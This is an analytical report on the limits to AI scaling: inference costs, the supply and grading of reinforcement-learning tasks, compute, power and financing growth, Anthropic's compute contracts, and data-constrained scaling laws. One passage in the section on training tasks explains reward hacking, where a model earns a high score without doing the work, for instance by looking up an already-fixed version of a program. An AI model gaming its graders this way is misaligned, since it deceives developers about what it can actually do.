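Inference would then be the remaining way for more compute to help. By his account, most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model.

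In a later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to measure this burden using a METR chart of cost against time horizon. He divided the cost of each task by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, though he had data on only a few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were partly estimates.

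A longer task costs more whether a person or an AI does it, so the cost of inference should be divided by the length of the task. Only a rising cost per hour of human work supports the claim that AI is becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this distinction and concludes that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable spending on inference.

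### How long the cost burden lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is consistent with much of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough reasoning, adding inference often seems cheaper than adding reinforcement learning. Training that unlocks harder tasks does so largely by letting the model make use of longer outputs, which cost more to generate.

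Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, models reason more concisely and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

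At those rates, a capability that first appears at 30 times the price users will pay becomes affordable in about one and a half to two years. The cost of long reasoning therefore delays wide use more than it prevents it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score fell rapidly, but that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. The newest capabilities may keep getting more expensive even as last year's become cheap. The fall in prices might also slow. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones, and that models below some size may never handle long, varied work.

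It also questions the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and better methods can change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with their recipe as with an older method. If OpenAI's training had improved by as much since o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. But those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and gains that follow an S-curve eventually shrink.

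Ord seems right that scaling up the same kind of reinforcement learning gets very expensive, but his argument that this must slow AI progress assumes methods don't improve. Later evidence doesn't settle the question. Xiaomi spent only $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two new models, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Large companies could easily afford ten times that, so at least some developers could still make gains cheaply. METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up, though better methods could produce that speedup even while each extra chip adds less.

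### Are there enough tasks to train on?

Spending more on reinforcement learning also requires tasks for the model to practise on. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain drew on accounts from 18 people at companies that build or use such tasks. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which scores the attempt. Many tasks also need an environment, a simulated setting for the model to act in. In one example, the environment is a copy of Airbnb's website, the model is told to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader compares its answer with the correct one.

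A useful training task must be neither too easy nor too hard. The model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

The grader must also be hard to cheat. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. When the grader is easy to cheat, more compute makes reward hacking worse because training reinforces it.

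Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each one, so a flawed $200 task can waste twelve times its price in compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion, so money for tasks is not the main obstacle. The people Barber and Denain interviewed described quality control as the bottleneck, because supervising experts is harder than finding them.

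Variety matters as well as quantity, because skills transfer unevenly between subjects. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends roughly doubling the number of environments when the total budget grows tenfold. At 32 times the starting budget, the paper's split raised the share of unseen tasks solved by 8.3 percentage points compared with a naive split.

Models can now produce some of the tasks themselves. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) used software to generate, repair and check programming environments until 100 had passed. Each method it compared produced about 200 candidates and used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, each accepted environment would cost less than 30 cents. This approach works best where a program can run tests, and a task can pass automatic checks without teaching a model anything useful.

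Companies can keep making new training tasks, unlike human-written text, but tasks become too easy as models improve. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder ones, which are often harder to grade. A program can check a numerical answer instantly, but it can't as easily judge whether a slide deck is persuasive. ChinaTalk reports that vendors hire consultants and designers to write scoring guides for such work. Grading also uses compute, and it accounted for 12.7% of the reinforcement-learning cost of Xiaomi's larger model. Neither scoring guides nor using compute for grading yet gives a quick and dependable score for work whose quality shows only after months, such as a research plan.

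## How fast can compute grow, and what would a slowdown do?

A developer with plenty of training tasks still needs chips for the training. The leading companies have added chips very quickly for six years. To keep up that pace, they need more electricity, memory and borrowed money every year, and they have to plan buildings about two years ahead.

### Growth so far

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. According to its *Trends in AI*, the total increase over that period is about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a single training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

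The fivefold rate describes the years up to 2025 better than the present, because data are scarce after that. Developers of closed models disclose little about training, and there seems to be no published training compute figure for the leading models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models also do not always use more compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

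For 2026, the number of chips a company can use is better evidence. Analysts measure different chips in H100 equivalents. One equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table compares this growth with Epoch AI's other growth rates.

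| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in leading training runs | since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023–2025 | about 4× |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | about 3× |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.5× |

These growth rates must eventually converge. If sales of new computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock will eventually grow at that rate too. OpenAI's computing power can grow faster than the stock only if the company takes a larger share of it. The compute used in a training run can grow faster than OpenAI's total only if each run uses a larger share of the company's chips or lasts longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year but are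 unlikely to last much more than a year. Without that lengthening, training compute would have grown about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold.

The leading companies can still take a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's supply and quadruple their compute every year, while the total supply triples every year. After five years they have about 80% of it, and from then on their compute can grow little faster than the total.

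Single sites have grown about as fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, found that the leading clusters doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis held the record with 100,000 H100 equivalents. Its successor, Colossus 2, now has 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million, which would slow the doubling time to about 11 months. This forecast may be too low, because Epoch AI's data cover less than half of the world's AI compute. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

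### Electricity and grid connections

The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, roughly enough for a million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the power capacity of the largest site doubles every ten months. Computing power has grown even faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

In April 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. Epoch AI considered the power harder to find than the chips or the money. If the power of the largest AI site keeps doubling every ten months from about one gigawatt in late 2026, it will reach 9 gigawatts around the middle of 2029, a year earlier than Epoch AI projected.

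Each site also needs a connection to the grid. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The orders suggest that regulators see a problem with the rules, but they don't show how much computing capacity is waiting for a connection.

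Companies have partly got round limits on electricity by spending more. Anthropic promised in February to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need, and to use less power when demand peaks. It is also using developers that already control scarce power connections and permits to build five sites in parallel. So far, electricity seems to have had more effect on where companies build and how much they pay than on whether they can build at all.

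### Chips and memory

A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, not logic dies, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. If that is right, making more logic dies that year would have added few finished chips.

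Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is about a tenth of all the AI computing power chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

The world's total compute is growing more slowly than it did. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, as one would expect if demand exceeded supply.

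### Money and building time

The cost of leading training runs has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, because developers' chip purchases have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. The large cloud and internet companies pay for much of the equipment. Their capital investments totaled $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and are on trend to reach $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter, five of these companies would together invest more than their operations brought in. They would then have to use their savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing investment at that rate.

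Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. They also lent $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

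That conclusion depends on suppliers with stronger credit than Anthropic's. Broadcom agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the TPU debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. They charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported portion, partly because the supported debt is also repaid first. The case is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing AI company when a richer one shares the risk, but weaker evidence about what they would do without such a partner.

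The money needed becomes much harder to raise once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require investment to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, compute would keep growing but more slowly, since even constant spending adds chips each year, and the new chips are better.

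Customers might also stop wanting more compute. Spending on computers reached about 1% of American GDP in 2000, and that share then fell for a quarter of a century. Epoch AI has argued that spending on AI could avoid this pattern if AI can replace human labour widely.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that runs short of compute in late 2026 and starts building then will not have the new capacity before late 2028. Until then, it can rent capacity that others have built, as Anthropic did in May when it took over Colossus 1 from xAI, now part of SpaceX.

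### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, two years on

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered limits from power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays in training that adding chips cannot remove). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, could be feasible by the end of the decade. The Decoder reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

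The forecast fits the existing data. Its figures imply that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used 25 times as much 28 months later, which is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. The 2030 figure is 400 times Grok 4's compute, and when a developer could reach it depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth per year after Grok 4 | Date of a run with 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
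|---|---|
| 5× | spring 2029 |
| 4× | late 2029 |
| 3× | end of 2030 |
| 2.5× | early 2032 |

A developer whose runs grew only as fast as sales of new chips would reach the 2030 target about a year late. The 2025 shortage of packaging and memory was an example of the chip constraint Epoch AI had identified. But the 2024 study assessed technical feasibility, and companies may decide not to spend the money. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI study, includes a change in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend.

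### Anthropic's compute bill

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the US public. The company reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, and serving customers cost $2.38 billion.

Anthropic did not disclose how it divides its compute between research, training and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the split by subtracting the cost of serving customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude from total compute spending. That left at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic's own use includes everyday office work, so the share that went directly into better models was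 somewhat lower.

Anthropic also stated that it had consistently operated in an environment where "customer demand exceeds available compute". Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described usage limits and outages that affected paying users in April. A company about to sell shares has a reason to emphasise demand, but it is also legally responsible for what it tells investors. The statement is strong evidence that compute limited Anthropic's sales, but less direct evidence that compute limited its research, which received most of the supply. However, Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool, so each chip it gives to research is unavailable to paying customers.

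The company has since committed itself to far larger amounts. These are the main contracts, with figures from the filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, on five-year leases | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
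| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. The SpaceXAI capacity is the easiest for Anthropic to give up, but SpaceXAI can also end that agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose the capacity quickly.

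Anthropic's public filing leaves the total for its planned compute spending blank. The totals in the press are journalists' sums, and none is a fixed debt of that size. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542–567 billion. Tom's Hardware got $782–807 billion by adding firm minimums, upper limits and estimates. Reuters had reported at least $518 billion over a decade from an earlier confidential draft, about 80% of it payable regardless of use.

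Anthropic needs much higher revenue to pay for all this. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and a reported $16.8 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calls the third-quarter slowdown in growth the biggest open question about the company's finances. If growth keeps slowing, Anthropic could go from a shortage of chips to having more than it needs to serve its customers.

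### Does capability follow compute?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives one way to test the claim. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it later corrected its method, which lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

METR has too few long tasks to follow the trend much further. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it could report only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. The measure therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

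Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially, but so did many other things in AI, including spending and staff. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly make up for it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how much. They assumed that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. They also assumed that algorithms improve according to a standard economic formula for the production of ideas:

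dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how strongly progress responds to it, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

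growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. All the growth rates are exponential. If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To check that γ is roughly constant, they compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in compute but hardly in method. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they allowed for models whose training had not used compute optimally. That value was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would multiply the horizon by about 2.8. The largest models fell slightly below the fitted line, and they do not treat the test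 as decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The 50% time horizon would then reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown in compute growth delays longer horizons more, because reaching them takes more doublings at the slower rate. Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours and doubles every seven months, and growth in compute then halves, so that each doubling takes 14 months. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would take 53 months instead of 27, a delay of 26 months. A working year of 2,000 hours would take 103 months instead of 52, a delay of 51 months. The slight bend in the data is weak evidence that returns to compute are diminishing. If they are, the delays are longer still, and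 a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

The forecast cannot be tested until the slowdown happens, but the formula already fits the years since 2024 poorly. The time horizon's doubling time fell by half, which under the formula would have required compute growth to rise from fourfold to sixteenfold a year, but OpenAI's computing power kept growing about fourfold. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could explain the difference, since neither has to follow the old relationship between training compute and time horizon.

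The main objection is to the assumption that only experimental compute improves algorithms, which excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing researchers' work. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable, and in an appendix they add human labour to the formula. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

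AI labour could grow much faster than human staff. With different inputs, their extended formula implies that the horizon would keep its old pace, even with compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold a year, if effective research labour grew nearly sevenfold a year. This assumes that extra labour can make up for experiments lost to slower compute growth. AI systems doing research also need compute to run.

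## Is usable training data running out?

A developer that follows the Chinchilla split needs about ten times as much text for every hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, while the text on the public web probably grows by less than 10% a year. Developers will eventually have too little new text for the compute they have. How much that holds them back depends on how much a model can still learn from text it has already seen, and on whether model-written text can replace human-written text.

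### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the stock of public human-written text with the amount developers train on. Its 2024 revision estimates that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the revision gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the index, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

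Much of this text is too low in quality to help train a model. The researchers judged from earlier studies of filtering that developers could use 10–40% of web text after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest known training sets of 2024 held 10–15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of how much text developers would need to use their future compute. Their median estimate is that demand will match the stock of text in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on extra text to save on inference would reach that point a year or two earlier.

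Training on all private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even though social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. It would also violate users' privacy, and no single company controls all of the text. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

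### The forecast in 2026

The forecast window has opened, but the leading companies do not publish how much text they train on, so checking the forecast means estimating the amount from training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and on Ord's reading about half of that went to reinforcement learning. A compute-optimal pre-training run with the other half, at 20 tokens per parameter, would use about 29 trillion tokens, or 7% of the effective stock. If xAI instead trained a smaller model on five times as many tokens per parameter, the total would be about 65 trillion. The forecast's growth rate, applied to 10 trillion tokens in 2024, gives 24 trillion for 2025, so Grok 4 was probably on the projected path or somewhat ahead.

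In the forecast, developers exhaust the stock with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times Grok 4's total. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run that size comes around mid-2028, and if it grows fourfold, late that year. Pre-training will reach that level later if reinforcement learning, which needs tasks more than text, keeps taking a large share of the compute. So 2028 still looks reasonable as a central estimate, but this check is loose because it uses the forecast's own rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It could not detect a company that already trains on far more text than the rule implies.

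### Why fixed data puts a floor under the loss

In the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited text adds 2085.43/D^0.3658 to the loss, where D is the number of training tokens. If a developer can't get more text, adding parameters doesn't shrink this term, so the reducible loss can't fall below it.

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, as Meta had for Llama 3 in 2024. The compute-optimal model for that much text has about 920 billion parameters and takes 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The table shows how the reducible loss changes as the developer's compute grows. Because the amount of text is fixed, all the extra compute goes into a larger model.

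| Compute | Text fixed at 15 trillion tokens | Unlimited fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 10 times as much | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| 100 times as much | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| No limit | 0.032 | 0 |

The shortage hardly matters over the first tenfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase, the developer with fixed text has almost twice the reducible loss of the one with unlimited text, and gains almost nothing from more compute.

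At the best split, about half of the reducible loss comes from limited text, so about half remains in the end, however much text the developer starts with. But the formula assumes that the model sees each token only once.

### What a repeated token is worth

Developers can also train on the same text in several full passes, called epochs. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what the extra passes add. At the time, the first version of the Villalobos forecast still had high-quality English text running out by 2024. Other researchers have since found that well-filtered web text can train better models than hand-picked sources, which makes the usable stock much larger.

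Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed fraction of the repeat before it. The values then form a geometric series, and the sum is approximately

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes means R = 3. D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and its fitted value is 15.4. For four passes, D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))), or 3.7 times the unique text.

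| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

Forty passes over the same data take ten times as much compute as four and give about four times as much effective data. The claim about four passes has good direct support. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens.

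Repeating data lowers the floor on the reducible loss but does not remove it. If D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, four passes over 15 trillion tokens lower the floor from 0.032 to 0.020, and unlimited passes lower it to 0.011. This does not push the expected shortage beyond 2028, because Villalobos and colleagues already counted repetition in their effective stock.

The law can predict that extra passes over the data will stop helping, but not that they will make a model worse. When Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it, they left out runs they had identified as getting worse from too many passes or parameters.

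### Training with far more compute than text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) focuses on those omitted runs. The Stanford team studied how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The Chinchilla ratio would suggest only about 10 million parameters for that much text.

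With ordinary settings, too many passes made the loss rise. The models were overfitting, meaning they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting other text. Larger models did not solve this, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss was about 3.75. The earlier law cannot describe such results because the loss it predicts only falls or levels off.

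Their simplest remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Once the combined size was large enough, this ensemble did better than a single model of the same size. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 with ever larger ensembles of ever larger models.

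They measured the saving by how much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. The estimated limit of 3.17 corresponds to 5.17 times as much text, but reaching it would require infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss for which the ordinary method would need 3.75 times as much text. The savings were similar when they repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

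If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training them took roughly 10,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same text. A developer already using most of its chips for one run could not supply that much. The final model can still take little compute to run. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single model of that size on the generated and original text together. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

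They also took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. Combining eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens gave an average score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for the standard method on 73 billion tokens. The roughly 18-fold difference in tokens overstates the gain from reusing data, because nearly two-fifths of the improvement over the standard method on 4 billion tokens came from updating the parameters after smaller batches of text. The run on 73 billion tokens did not have that advantage.

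### Limits set by compute, data or model size

In 2026, several teams tried to predict when repetition stops paying. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla formula and added a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest form is

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as unique text increases. Strong weight decay reduced it by about 70%, which helps explain the Stanford result.

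They also tested the model size and number of passes over the data that the penalty implies. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the predicted optimum was 950 million parameters and seven passes under the Muennighoff law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new law. The larger model predicted unseen text clearly better. Most of their other models had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters.

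The compute-data scaling law that Qin and colleagues published in July 2026 separates three situations. Training is compute-bound while further passes over the existing text, or paraphrases of it, still lower the loss. It becomes data-bound when only fresh text would lower the loss. It is model-bound when neither more passes nor fresh text would help a model of that size.

The law replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with D + ηD′, where D is now only fresh text and D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. η is the value of one such token compared with a fresh one. Muennighoff and colleagues had used the same R* for every model, but here it depends on the model and the text:

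R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The fitted exponents for repetition, ρ and σ, are both about −0.4, so the maximum benefit of repetition falls as fresh text per parameter increases and, if that ratio is fixed, as the model grows. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, endless repetition is worth about 14 extra copies of the text for a model with 30 million parameters, but only about four for one with 600 million. At a given ratio, larger models therefore go from compute-bound to data-bound after fewer passes.

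The largest model in these experiments had 600 million parameters. Qin and colleagues extend the law to larger models and conclude that the usual rule of four passes suits models of about 3 billion parameters with roughly 20 fresh tokens per parameter. Fewer passes would suit larger models at the same ratio, or models with more fresh tokens per parameter.

A later paper disputes part of this. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained every model size on several amounts of fresh text and read the value of repetition directly from those runs. Qin and colleagues had inferred it from a fitted formula, which can turn tiny errors in loss into large errors in the value of a token. In the direct measurements, a second pass was nearly as good as fresh text throughout, and repeated tokens held their value better when a model trained on more tokens per parameter, the opposite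 of what Qin and colleagues found. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts every token processed, including repeats. This is four to five passes for small training budgets and about ten for the largest, almost regardless of model size.

The papers also differ on how model size affects the value of repeating a fixed collection of text. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion, though their main set of runs stopped at 361 million. In the law from Qin and colleagues, repetition adds about as much for a large model as for a small one, because the larger model also has less fresh text per parameter and the two effects cancel.

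These disagreements make a large difference at commercial scale. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the constants from Qin and colleagues imply that repeating the data endlessly would be worth about a fifth of one extra copy of it. By Chai and Xiong's formula, repeated tokens would keep at least half their value for nine or ten passes. Both calculations go hundreds of times beyond the models anyone tested, so a leading developer cannot judge from the small experiments how close it is to being limited by data. The 8.7-billion-parameter run by Muennighoff and colleagues is the largest direct test among these studies, and it supports only about four passes.

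Changing the type of model may help less than early results suggested. A diffusion language model learns to fill in words hidden at random positions, so it has different blanks to fill each time it passes over the same text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted that one with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before it got worse. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the advantage came from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that had weak settings. On 100 million tokens, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, with a loss of 3.42 against 3.48. Adding hidden words to ordinary training still helped a little, which Xu and colleagues estimated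 was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

### Good text again, or worse text once?

Token counts ignore quality, and a developer can usually get more text by accepting worse text. Villalobos and colleagues describe a case in which a model did best after researchers had discarded 90% of the raw web text. But stricter filtering leaves less text, so the model has to be trained on the same text more times.

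Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off at Apple in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They ranked web documents with an automatic quality filter and mixed the best ones with ordinary web text. The top 1% came to only 26 million tokens, and repeating it soon caused overfitting. Roughly the top 5% worked best in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The best filter therefore gets looser as compute grows, so a developer that keeps its filter fixed may cause its own data shortage. The test measured loss on the kind of text the filter had been trained to recognise, which is only one definition of quality.

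They also found that repeating a scarce source is much safer when the rest of the training text is fresh. In more than 2,000 runs with German text, mathematics and other material, models could reuse the scarce part 15 to 20 times. Companies that repeat only their best material can therefore probably go well beyond four passes on it, although the largest model tested had only 805 million parameters.

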